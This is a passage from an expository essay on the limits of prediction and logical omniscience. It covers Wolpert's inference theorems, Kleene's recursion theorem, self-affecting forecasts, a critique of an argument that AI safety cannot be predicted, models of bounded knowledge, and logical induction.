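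Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but asks what would stop the demon from guessing correctly. Determinism can provide most of the answer. The past state that the demon is trying to guess already contains the causes of its guess, its calculation and its typing. Some past states lead to a wrong guess, others to an arithmetic slip, a typing mistake or a broken box. No past state leads to a correct guess, a correct calculation, an honest report and a working box together, because it would have to make the light flash both colours. Nothing in the future affects the guess. Dorst might call this a restatement of the impossibility, but it does explain where the error comes from, and it requires no special view of laws or time.

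### Wolpert's theorems on Laplace's demon

David Wolpert, who works on the physics of computation, proved that the demon can fail even without a contrary box. His proof starts from a very general definition of prediction. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he points out that predicting, observing and remembering share a structure in which a person or machine starts with a question about the world and ends with a yes or a no. He calls anything with this structure an inference device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version of the theory.

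Let U be the set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of time. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the way the device is set up in each history, including which question it faces. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Now let Γ be a feature of the world with at least two possible values, such as the state of the sky at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

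Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise.

For every question of the form "Does Γ have the value γ?", some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer.

A universe with three possible histories is enough for an example. The first four columns below use the numbers from one of Wolpert's examples, with the sky as the feature Γ.

| History | Setup | Device's answer | Sky at noon | Correct answer to "Is your answer no?" |
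|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy | no |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy | yes |
| c | 1 | no | clear | yes |

This device infers the sky. Under setup 1, it correctly answers "Will it be cloudy?", because the answer is yes in history a, where the sky is cloudy, and no in history c, where it is clear. Under setup 2, it correctly answers "Will it be clear?", because setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the answer is no and the sky is cloudy.

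But no setup works for the question "Is your answer no?". In every row, the correct answer in the last column is the opposite of the device's answer. Adding histories or setups would not help, because each new row would have the same mismatch. This proves Wolpert's first theorem, that for every device there is some feature of the world it does not infer. In symbols, take Γ to be Y and γ to be −1. To infer this feature, the device would need a setup for which Y(u) = −Y(u), which is impossible because Y(u) is either 1 or −1, and neither equals its own negative.

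A question about the state of the whole world at noon can have the same effect as a question about the device itself. Suppose the device answers at 11. Let V be the set of states the world could be in at 11 in which the device answers yes, and let V′ be the set of states that these become by noon. Suppose we ask the device, "Will the world be outside V′ at noon?" If different states never evolve into the same state, as in classical mechanics, the world will be outside V′ at noon if and only if the device did not answer yes. So either answer, yes or no, will be wrong.

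The proof uses only the definition, so it applies to a device more powerful than any computer, and to a finite world without chaos or quantum mechanics. The device fails because the question is about the same yes or no that it must use to answer correctly. Wolpert points out that it still fails if its program contains the correct answer, or if the event is already over when it answers, which suggests that the theorem is not specifically about the future. The theorem still allows a lot of prediction, since Wolpert proves that for any single feature of the world there is a device that infers it. Inference requires a guarantee, so a device that fails to infer something may still be right about it most of the time.

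A second demon may be able to answer the question that the first cannot. Wolpert's second theorem is that two such devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, which means that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

To see why, suppose Alice and Bob are distinguishable and can infer each other's answers. Then Bob has a setup for the question "Is Alice's answer yes?" that guarantees his answer is the same as hers. Alice has a setup for "Is Bob's answer no?" that guarantees her answer is the opposite of his. Since they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

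The second theorem shows that banning questions about a device's own answer would not remove the limit, since neither Alice nor Bob faces such a question. It also means that in a group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. Laplace could not get around this by having an overseer choose the right demon for each question, because the overseer and its demons would together count as one device, and the first theorem would apply to it. But if setting up Alice's device partly determines the setup of Bob's, the second theorem's condition is not met, and they may be able to infer each other.

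### A program that contains its own code

None of these failures comes from a device's ignorance of how it works. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can build its own full code from instructions it contains. It doesn't need to contain a copy of that code, which would make the program longer than itself if it contained anything more.

Let T be any computable task that takes a program's code and an input. The theorem guarantees a program e whose result on every input y is T(e, y). So for any such task, some program performs it on its own code. The proof constructs e in three steps.

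1. For any program x, let s(x) be the program that, given an input y, runs x on the pair (x, y). Writing the code of s(x) from the code of x is routine text editing.
2. Let d be the program that, given a pair (x, y), writes out the code of s(x) and then computes T(s(x), y).
3. Let e be s(d). Given y, e runs d on the pair (d, y). So it computes T(s(d), y), which is T(e, y).

If T is the task of counting the characters in the code, for example, e will output its own length.

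The theorem also strengthens the earlier example of the contrary program, which was sure to defeat the forecaster only on the question that matched its own number. Let T be the task of running the forecaster on the code and the input, then outputting the opposite of its forecast. By Kleene's theorem, some program carries out T with its own code. The forecast it gets of its own output is therefore wrong on every input, even though the program contains both the forecaster and its own full code.

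A program cannot replace a forecaster by running its own code to see what happens. The copy it runs will reach the same instruction and start running another copy, and so on without end. Any other way of fully simulating the run would also fail, because simulating a run of n steps one by one takes at least n steps, which leaves no time within the run to output the result.

Many programs, however, have a shortcut for predicting themselves. A program that always outputs "no" can announce this in advance. Another can choose its output early, announce it and then stick to it. People do something similar when they announce a decision, though predicting a choice while still making it raises further problems. Kleene's theorem and the diagonal argument therefore allow some programs to predict themselves perfectly, and rule out only a general method that works for every program, including those that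 act contrary to the forecast.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster may be able to escape the paradox by announcing a probability instead of a yes or a no. Suppose that when the forecaster announces a chance p that an act will happen, the actual chance becomes 1 − p. A forecast of 0.8 is then wrong, because the chance becomes 0.2, but a forecast of 0.5 is correct. A prediction that stays correct after the thing predicted has reacted to it is called a fixed point.

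In 1954 Herbert Simon, and independently Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed points to show that public forecasts in politics and economics need not undermine themselves. Suppose a candidate's supporters become complacent when a forecast looks good, so that announcing a vote share of p leads to an actual share of 0.70 − 0.25p. A forecast of 60% would lead to a result of 55%. A forecast of 56%, the fixed point, would lead to a result of 0.70 − 0.14 = 0.56, as announced. The pollster can therefore publish an accurate forecast if they know how voters will react to it.

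An announced forecast can be correct whenever the actual chance varies continuously, without jumps, as the announced chance changes. Let r(p) be the actual chance after someone announces p. Because chances lie between 0 and 1, r(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1. Since it varies continuously, it must equal 0 for some p in that range, where the announced chance equals the actual one. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once, under similar conditions.

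If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose an act is certain to happen when its announced chance is below 0.5 and certain not to happen otherwise. Then no announcement is correct, because the actual chance is 1 after any announcement below 0.5 and 0 after any other. It is easy to wire a deterministic version of Ismael's box this way. Announcing a probability does not help, because the forecaster's uncertainty does not make the box random.

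Adding a little noise to the box would restore the fixed point. Suppose the chance of a green flash is 1 for announcements up to 0.49, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 0.51 and stays there. Announcing 0.5 is then correct, but announcing 0.495 makes the chance 0.75, so the forecaster has to be very precise. A correct forecast of 0.5 also gives the listener no reason to expect one light over the other. Reflective oracles, a later construction for programs that reason about one another, avoid the problem of jumps by randomizing some answers.

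Some responses to a forecast have more than one fixed point. Suppose an analyst announces that a bank will fail with probability p, and depositors react in a way that makes the actual probability p². Forecasts of 0 and 1 are then both correct. The analyst cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, even though the bank survives if the forecast is 0 and fails if it is 1.

### Do these limits prevent us from predicting advanced AI?

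Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that we may be unable to make advanced AI safe because we cannot predict what it will do. They begin with a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program is safe to run. A program could start harming people if and only if some other computation halts, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this proves little about particular systems. Engineers build reliable calculators, even though the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator.

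They therefore offer an argument about each highly intelligent system separately.

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects how likely it is to cause harm.
3. So no such algorithm exists.

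They support the second premise by saying that a useful safety algorithm would have to be simpler than the system it tests, and that an intelligent enough system can use any mechanism much simpler than itself. This resembles Scriven's version of the paradox, where the device can work out the prediction without being told. They consider building systems that can't run their own safety test or can't read their own code, but see no practical way to do it. They also consider a test more complex than the system, but worry that it might be intelligent enough to need testing too.

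The argument depends mostly on the first premise. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they have no argument for it from first principles, but they find it intuitive that a reasoner must weigh its reasons to learn where they lead. The theorems above do not establish this. Kleene's theorem shows that for each forecaster there is a program that defeats it, but not that every program, or every intelligent one, defeats every forecaster. A contradiction follows only if a system that can predict itself also has some tendency to act against the prediction, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that tendency.

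A reasoner can also be certain that a result will be acceptable without knowing what it will be. For example, suppose a chess program searches deeply for a move and then passes its choice through a filter that blocks illegal moves. We can prove that it will never move a rook diagonally, without knowing where it will move next. The program could prove this about itself and would still have to search for its move. If the second premise means that a safety test would reveal only that the outcome is safe, it doesn't conflict with the first. If it means that the test would reveal the outcome of the deliberation, it is false in cases like this. Harm is far harder to define than an illegal chess move, which is a serious practical obstacle to building a similar filter for an AI system, but the argument describes a different obstacle.

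Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument does not apply to predictions that are merely probable. People can often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. So even if both premises were true, the argument would rule out only certainty about safety. To cast doubt on probable predictions too, they cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result often summarized as the claim that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. They suggest that a system able to control an advanced AI would be about as complex and as dangerous as the AI. But a regulator has to model only what matters for the quantity it regulates, just as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without representing every air molecule in it.

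Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines limits on proof with limits on forecasting. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant. A forecaster that can tolerate an error of δ therefore has a horizon of at most

T(ε) = (1/λ) ln(δ / Cε).

With λ = 1 per day, C = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the horizon is ln 1000, or about 6.9 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would only double the horizon, to about 13.8 days.

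Ganguly's main proposition is that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictor stays accurate. Ganguly sketches a proof that relates this task to the halting problem, because the system would have to check its predictor's error for every starting state at every time. The sketch also appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

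The sketch does not establish the proposition. If errors grow as fast as the formula requires, the predictor must fail by time T(ε), so the system has to check only up to that known time. Some of those checks might be impossible to compute, but the sketch does not construct an environment where they are. The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap, because a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still prove that a particular forecast is accurate.

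No algorithm can compute a predictor's horizon in every environment, and this is easy to prove without appealing to chaos. For any program, we can design an environment that matches the predictor's forecasts exactly while the program runs and departs from them if it stops. The horizon is infinite if and only if the program never stops, so computing the horizon in every such environment would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof leaves open whether an agent can compute its horizon in a particular environment.

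Ganguly also suggests that errors in language models' long chains of reasoning may come from finite prediction limits instead of flaws in implementation, but describes this as an illustration, not an empirical finding. Testing it would require measuring how errors grow as the models reason, since a sequence of words need not behave like a chaotic physical system. For example, a model might correct a mistake several steps later, which would shrink the error.

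## Must an ideal reasoner know every logical consequence of what it knows?

A forecast can fail because the thing it describes reacts to it, but people also make mistakes about numbers, which don't react. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 67 in a list of exponents p for which he believed 2^p − 1 was prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, is composite, meaning that it is the product of smaller numbers, but his test did not reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole found in 1903 that they are 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287.

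Lucas and Cole worked out the answer from the rules of arithmetic, without new observations of the world. Mersenne knew those rules, so if he had been logically omniscient, he would have known the answer too. Yet a sensible person could have been unsure. Of the 18 primes below 67, nine give a prime when used as the exponent and nine give a composite number. Suppose Ann knows this record and the rules of arithmetic but has made no further calculation. It seems reasonable for her to give M an even chance of being prime.

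### Two routes to omniscience

M is composite in every possible world. So in Hintikka's model of knowledge, as in the example of Zoe and the hen, Ann knows that M is composite even if she has done no arithmetic.

Replacing knowledge with degrees of belief does not avoid the problem. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic, and suppose Ann is certain of them. "If A, then M is composite" is a truth of logic, so the probability axioms require her to give it credence 1, and therefore to give "M is composite" credence 1 too. Her actual credences, 0.5 in "prime" and 0.5 in "composite", sum to 1 but still violate the axioms. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, point out that standard probability models also give logically equivalent claims the same probability, even if the agent does not recognize that they are equivalent. Since Ann is certain of A, she must be exactly as confident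 of "it is raining" as of "it is raining and M is composite".

### The betting argument

Nobody thinks that people are logically omniscient. The usual defence of requiring omniscience is that it is an ideal of rationality, which people can fall short of without being to blame. Hintikka read his own principles in roughly this way. If Mersenne accepts the rules of arithmetic and says that M is prime, we can argue him out of his position without giving him any new information about the world, so the position is indefensible even if he could not have known that. David Christensen argued in 2004 that human limits excuse such failures but do not lower the standard. Similarly, a proof with a mistake too subtle for anyone to notice is still invalid.

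A betting argument appears to support this defence. With credence 0.5 that M is prime, Ann will pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is. M is not prime, so she loses her $50 in every possible world. More generally, an agent with credence c in a logical truth will sell, for 100c dollars, a ticket that pays $100 if it is true. The agent then loses 100(1 − c) dollars whatever happens, unless c = 1. This argument is very similar to the one for probabilism, so it seems that anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

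Savage was uneasy about this consequence of his own theory. In 1967 he observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking objected the same year that the bookmaker has to do the calculation too. A bookmaker who knows no more than Ann cannot tell whether to sell her the ticket or buy it from her. A bookmaker who has done Lucas's work can take her money, but so can one who already knows the result of a race, and we don't call people irrational for not knowing which horse has won. In the standard argument, by contrast, the bookmaker only has to notice that $75 and $30 add up to more than $100.

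A defender can reply that the bookmaker only illustrates the problem, which is that Ann's bet loses in every possible world, whereas a bet on a horse loses only in some. But this reply depends on which possibilities count. Hacking proposed using personal possibility, on which something is possible for Ann until she knows that it is false. Her bet on M is not a sure loss in that sense. The betting argument cannot establish which sense to use, so it does not show that her credence is irrational. It does show that she could gain from calculating, though whether a calculation is worth the effort is a separate question.

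The ideal is also poor advice for someone who cannot reach it. An agent who tries to follow it by being certain one way or the other about every arithmetical claim may end up like Mersenne, who was wrongly certain that M was prime and would have paid $100 for Ann's ticket. A Bayesian who starts with credence 0 that M is composite cannot raise that credence by conditionalizing, so Ann's doubt leaves her better able to learn from Lucas.

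### Learning what a theory implies

Scientists also learn logical facts, which can change their view of a theory. By 1915 astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein then showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the new theory.

Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that Bayesians have trouble explaining why. Let T be the theory and E the evidence about Mercury. Since everyone already knew E, its credence was 1, and so

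Cr(T given E) = Cr(T and E) / Cr(E) = Cr(T).

Old evidence therefore cannot raise anyone's credence in T.

In 1983, Daniel Garber answered that Einstein had instead learned L, the claim that T entails E. A logically omniscient agent has credence 1 in L from the start, so Garber dropped the requirement of logical omniscience. He treated L as a basic sentence with no internal structure and required only that the agent give zero credence to "T and L, but not E". He then proved that credences in sentences like L can lie strictly between 0 and 1 without violating the probability axioms.

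Suppose a physicist has credence 0.2 in T. She thinks there is a 60% chance that T entails E if T is true, and a 10% chance if T is false. Her credence in L, the claim that T entails E, is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. When she learns L, her credence in T rises to 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6.

The same thing happens within mathematics. Mersenne's list also included the exponent 257. Lucas's discovery about M gave people a reason to trust the list less, and the entry for 257 also turned out to be wrong. A logically omniscient agent could not have reasoned this way, because it would have had no doubt about either entry.

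Garber's proposal gives up only part of logical omniscience, since his agent still knows every truth that depends only on "and", "or" and "not". The proposal shows that learning L *can* raise the credence in T, but not that it should, because that depends on numbers like the 60% and 10% above. It is also better at explaining why the discovery mattered in 1915 than why Mercury's orbit is still evidence for relativity now that physicists know both E and L.

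### The complexity objection

Turing called it a fallacy to assume that all the consequences of a fact spring to mind along with it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, quotes this remark and argues that philosophers should ask how much work it takes to find the consequences. Computer scientists measure this work by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while the best factoring method Aaronson cites takes about 2^(n^(1/3)), which is far larger when n is large. Anyone can check Cole's multiplication by hand in a few minutes, but he reportedly said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

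This difference affects what we count as knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1. Aaronson observes that "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" also specifies exactly one prime, and a program could find it, but nobody would say we know that prime. He suggests this is because we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of the first number but not of the second. Similarly, people before Cole could describe "the smallest prime factor of M" without knowing what it was.

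This difference disappears for a logically omniscient agent. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. If none does, the formula is unsatisfiable and its negation is a logical truth. If the agent has not ruled out any combination of values for the variables, it is certain of the negation exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Its credences therefore contain the answer to every satisfiability problem, and the theory does not account for the computation needed to find it.

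Such an agent could factor M just by checking whether formulas are satisfiable. It would write a formula whose variables are the binary digits of two numbers, and which is true when both numbers are greater than 1 and their product is M. The smaller factor has at most 34 binary digits. The agent would check whether the formula is satisfiable with the first of these digits set to 1, keep the 1 if so and change it to 0 if not, then do the same for each remaining digit. After 34 checks, it would have the whole factor.

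Tens of thousands of other problems reduce to satisfiability. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Another such problem is deciding whether a claim has a proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson recounts that Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about this problem in 1956, saying that a fast enough method would let machines take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

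This limits what the ideal can explain, though it doesn't make the ideal contradictory. RSA encryption, for example, relies on publishing a number whose two prime factors are secret. The private key follows logically from the published number, so a logically omniscient eavesdropper already knows it. A theory in which every agent is logically omniscient cannot explain why encryption works, so Halpern and Pucella list security among the fields that need a different model of knowledge.

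### Models of agents who miss consequences

The most direct solution lets the agent consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic or arithmetic fail. Ann can then consider one world where M is prime and another where it is composite, and give each a probability of 0.5. Halpern and Pucella think this approach describes her state of mind more naturally than the alternatives do.

But impossible worlds permit far too much. Halpern and Pucella prove that without restrictions on these worlds, the probability of a single claim need only lie between 0 and 1. The probabilities of a claim and its negation need not sum to 1, so the model allows the bettor who pays $105 for tickets that together pay $100. A theorist can require exactly one of "M is prime" and "M is composite" to hold in each world, but must then decide how much other arithmetic to keep. If Cole's multiplication comes out right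 in the world where M is prime, Ann could discover that the world is impossible by checking the multiplication. Halpern and Pucella suggest that agents often don't look at such worlds carefully. They found no general method for choosing which impossible worlds to include.

Awareness models use only possible worlds and add a list of sentences that the agent is aware of. To know a sentence, the agent must be aware of it, and it must be true in every world the agent considers. This works well for someone who has never thought of a possibility, but it does not suit Ann, who understands the question about M. We can leave "M is composite" off her list, but she still considers no world in which M is prime. The probability axioms also still hold, so her credence that M is composite is 1 even though she does not know it.

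In models of algorithmic knowledge, an agent knows a claim if its own procedure returns "Yes" when given the claim. Suppose Ann's procedure is to try dividing by every number from 2 to a million. Given "2^11 − 1 is composite", it returns "Yes", because 2,047 = 23 × 89. Given "M is composite", it returns "?", because the smallest factor of M greater than 1 is over 193 million. These models therefore keep the connection between knowledge and the work needed to get it. However, the theorist has to specify a procedure, and "Ann knows that M is composite" means only that this procedure returns "Yes" for that claim. If the procedure is unsound, it may return "Yes" for both a claim and its negation.

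Halpern and Pucella show that models based on impossible worlds, awareness or algorithms can all represent an agent who knows exactly the sentences on any finite list we choose, provided that the agent need not consider any genuinely possible world. Such an agent might know "A and B" without knowing A. These models avoid omniscience by not assuming even the simplest deductions, so the theorist has to add back the ones a real agent would make.

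Lewis recalled once believing that a street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He and Robert Stalnaker explained such conflicting beliefs by dividing a person's beliefs into fragments. Each fragment is consistent and includes all its own consequences, but the person may fail to combine the fragments.

It is less clear how fragments could explain Ann's doubt. "M is composite" is true in every possible world, so it belongs to every fragment. Stalnaker answered that people who are ignorant of mathematics are really ignorant of which sentences express truths. Ann knows what the symbols mean, though, and the meanings and rules she knows imply that "M is prime" is false. Stalnaker can say that she holds these pieces of knowledge in separate fragments and that calculating brings them together. But each fragment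 is still logically omniscient, so she would need no computation to solve any satisfiability problem that fits inside one.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, start from ignorance instead of knowledge. An agent is ignorant whether a claim is true if it does not grasp the claim's topic, or if it considers both worlds where the claim is true and worlds where it is false. They adapt Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who knew whether England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid war with France, and either it can avoid nuclear war with France or it cannot", but William can be ignorant whether the second is true because he does not grasp its topic.

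This explains William's ignorance but not Ann's. She grasps what it is for M to be prime, and M is not prime in any possible world, so on this account she cannot be ignorant of whether it is. Kubyshkina and Petrolo's system has an explicit rule that an agent who grasps the topic of a theorem is not ignorant of whether it is true. They also model disbelieving ignorance, which is believing the opposite of a truth. Mersenne was in that state, but their definition would need a world where M is prime to describe him, unless he considers no world other than the actual one. To represent his mistake or Ann's doubt, we need impossible worlds or some account of the computation they have not done.

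### Propositional logic and arithmetic

In propositional logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives, logical omniscience is consistent and computable. A truth table can show whether any given statement follows from what the reasoner knows, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation required.

Nobody knows how much of that computation is avoidable. If P = NP, the number of steps needed to solve satisfiability grows only as a fixed power of the formula's length. Fortnow believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a proof in his lifetime. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* that Aaronson now feels a proof is close. Fortnow notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use.

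A related problem is 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three variables in each clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that solving it takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. OpenAI announced a similar result at almost the same time. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it would not help an agent with 300 basic claims.

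Enough computation will answer a single arithmetic question like the one about M. A refined version of Lucas's test settles whether M is prime in 65 rounds of squaring, and a modern computer can find the factors in under a second. But computing power alone does not let a reasoner know every consequence of the axioms, as the contrary program from the discussion of prediction shows.

Suppose a program could compute a credence for every arithmetical claim, giving 1 to whatever the axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute. Arithmetical claims include claims about what programs output, because we can encode programs and their runs as numbers. If a program stops, the axioms can prove what it outputs by following its run step by step. The credences would therefore correctly forecast the output of every program that stops, but the contrary program shows that no forecaster can do this, however much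 time or memory it has.

This makes omniscience about arithmetic uncomputable, but not contradictory. If the axioms are consistent, they have a definite set of consequences, and a program can list them one by one. But no program can tell, for every claim not yet on the list, whether it will ever appear. Knowing every *truth* of arithmetic is harder still, since Gödel's work implies that no program can list all the truths without including falsehoods. Yet in a model like Zoe's, the agent knows all the truths.

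A reasoner that runs on a computer must therefore leave some arithmetical questions open or risk answering them wrongly. It can still assign probabilities to the possible answers to open questions and revise them as it calculates, as logical induction does.

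## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved?

Suppose someone offers a bet on whether the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7. The answer follows from the definition of π, but nobody could realistically calculate it before the bet closes. Most people would put the chance at about one in ten, and would revise that estimate if someone calculated the digit. A theory of this kind of uncertainty should explain why 0.1 is a better answer than 0.5 before the calculation, and how the probability should change as the reasoner works on the problem.

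### Why a single table of probabilities will not do

No program can give every sentence of arithmetic a probability while obeying the usual axioms of probability. It would have to give 1 to everything the axioms of arithmetic prove and 0 to everything they refute, which the contrary program shows is impossible. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the same result in a way that shows how much information coherent probabilities contain. They require only that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has probability 1, and that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever the axioms rule out A and B together.

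No program can calculate P as accurately as we like. If one could, it could go through all the sentences in order and keep either the sentence or its negation each time, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. At least one of the two always does, and the program could find it by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one was clearly above 0. The sentences it kept would never contradict one another or the axioms, because a contradictory combination has probability 0. The program would therefore generate a consistent theory that includes the axioms and settles every question of arithmetic, which is impossible by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

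Coherent probabilities exist, and a program can approach some of them by producing a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the right value. Mercier and colleagues construct examples but think they are of little use, because we can never tell how far the current guess is from the final one.

A further requirement, which the philosopher Haim Gaifman formulated in 1964, makes even this impossible. The probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. Take the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, the axioms prove each instance by calculation, so every instance has probability 1 and so does the general claim. If it is false, the axioms prove a counterexample, and the claim has probability 0. Either way, the reasoner cannot be uncertain about it.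 Mercier and colleagues extend the argument to all sentences of arithmetic. The only probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's condition give 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can approach it.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) showed that probabilities meeting a list of desirable requirements exist. But Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can even approximate them, a result cited by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues in *Logical Induction* (2016).

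In 2004 Gaifman proposed a weaker standard for reasoners with limited resources. A reasoner's probabilities have to respect only the logical relations it can prove using a limited set of sentences. Suppose Ann's set contains the rules of arithmetic and the sentence "M is prime", where M is 2^67 − 1, but nothing about particular products. She may then give that sentence a credence of 0.5. If she adds the lines of Cole's multiplication, the set contains a proof that M is composite, and her credence has to drop to 0. The standard allows Ann's initial doubt, but it would also have allowed a credence of 0.9, and it doesn't guarantee that her credences will improve as the set grows.

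### Prices and traders

Logical induction is a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it calculates. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The method produces a new table of probabilities every day. No single table has to be coherent, and the standard for judging the whole sequence is based on betting.

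1. A deductive process publishes theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. At that price it will buy or sell any number of shares that pay $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence.
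3. A trader is a program that places an order each day. An efficient trader has a time limit on day n that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵ steps. Its order may depend on past and present prices, but the amounts must vary continuously with them.
4. To value a trader's holdings on day n, consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems published so far true. The holdings have a value under each labelling.

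A trader exploits the reasoner if the value of the trader's holdings, across all days and all these labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The trader then risks only a limited amount for unlimited possible gain. A logical inductor is a reasoner that sets its prices so that no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 20, the trader can never be down by more than $10. From then on every share counts as $1, so the trader is $50 ahead by day 100. Its gains keep growing after that, so a logical inductor cannot keep the price at 50 cents.

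A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once the process publishes "A or B", every labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

This standard answers Hacking's objection that the bookmaker in the usual betting argument has to do the calculation too, because it counts only bookmakers whose calculations an efficient program could do. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, independently modelled fair bets on unproved statements and considered arbitrage by traders with limited computing resources.

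### Setting the prices at a fixed point

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that satisfies the criterion. The main step is to find prices at which a single known trader cannot profit. Suppose the trader's order for some sentence is to buy 2 − 5p shares at price p, where a negative number means a sale. At a price of 0.4 the trader neither buys nor sells, so the reasoner can post 0.4. Another trader might order 2 − p shares, and so buy at every possible price. The reasoner can post a price of 1, and the trader will pay $1 for a share that can't be worth more than $1.

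When an order covers many sentences, the amount for each may depend on all the prices, so the algorithm has to find the prices together. For a given list of prices, let T(φ) be the number of shares of sentence φ that the trader would buy, with negative values for sales. Consider the rule that changes each price p(φ) to p(φ) + T(φ), replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. Since T varies continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, so it cannot make a profit whichever sentences are true.

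The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars from its order on day n. The trader can therefore gain at most $1 in total over all days.

There are infinitely many efficient traders, however. The algorithm scales down each trader's orders to keep its losses within a budget, then merges the orders into those of one combined trader, including more traders each day. Garrabrant and colleagues design the combined trader so that it can exploit the prices if any efficient trader can. The algorithm therefore only needs to set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

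The continuity requirement is necessary because a discontinuous trader may leave the reasoner with no safe price to post, just as a forecast may have no fixed point when the reaction to it is discontinuous. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. A trader that buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one share at any other price would profit whatever price the reasoner posted. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between.

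### The price of a digit of π

Let claim n be "digit number A(n) of π is a 7", where A is a function that grows extremely fast. Garrabrant and colleagues use a version of the Ackermann function. Its first three values are 3, 7 and 61, and its fourth is far too large to write out. An efficient trader can state claim n on day n because the sentence is short, but it cannot calculate the digit in time.

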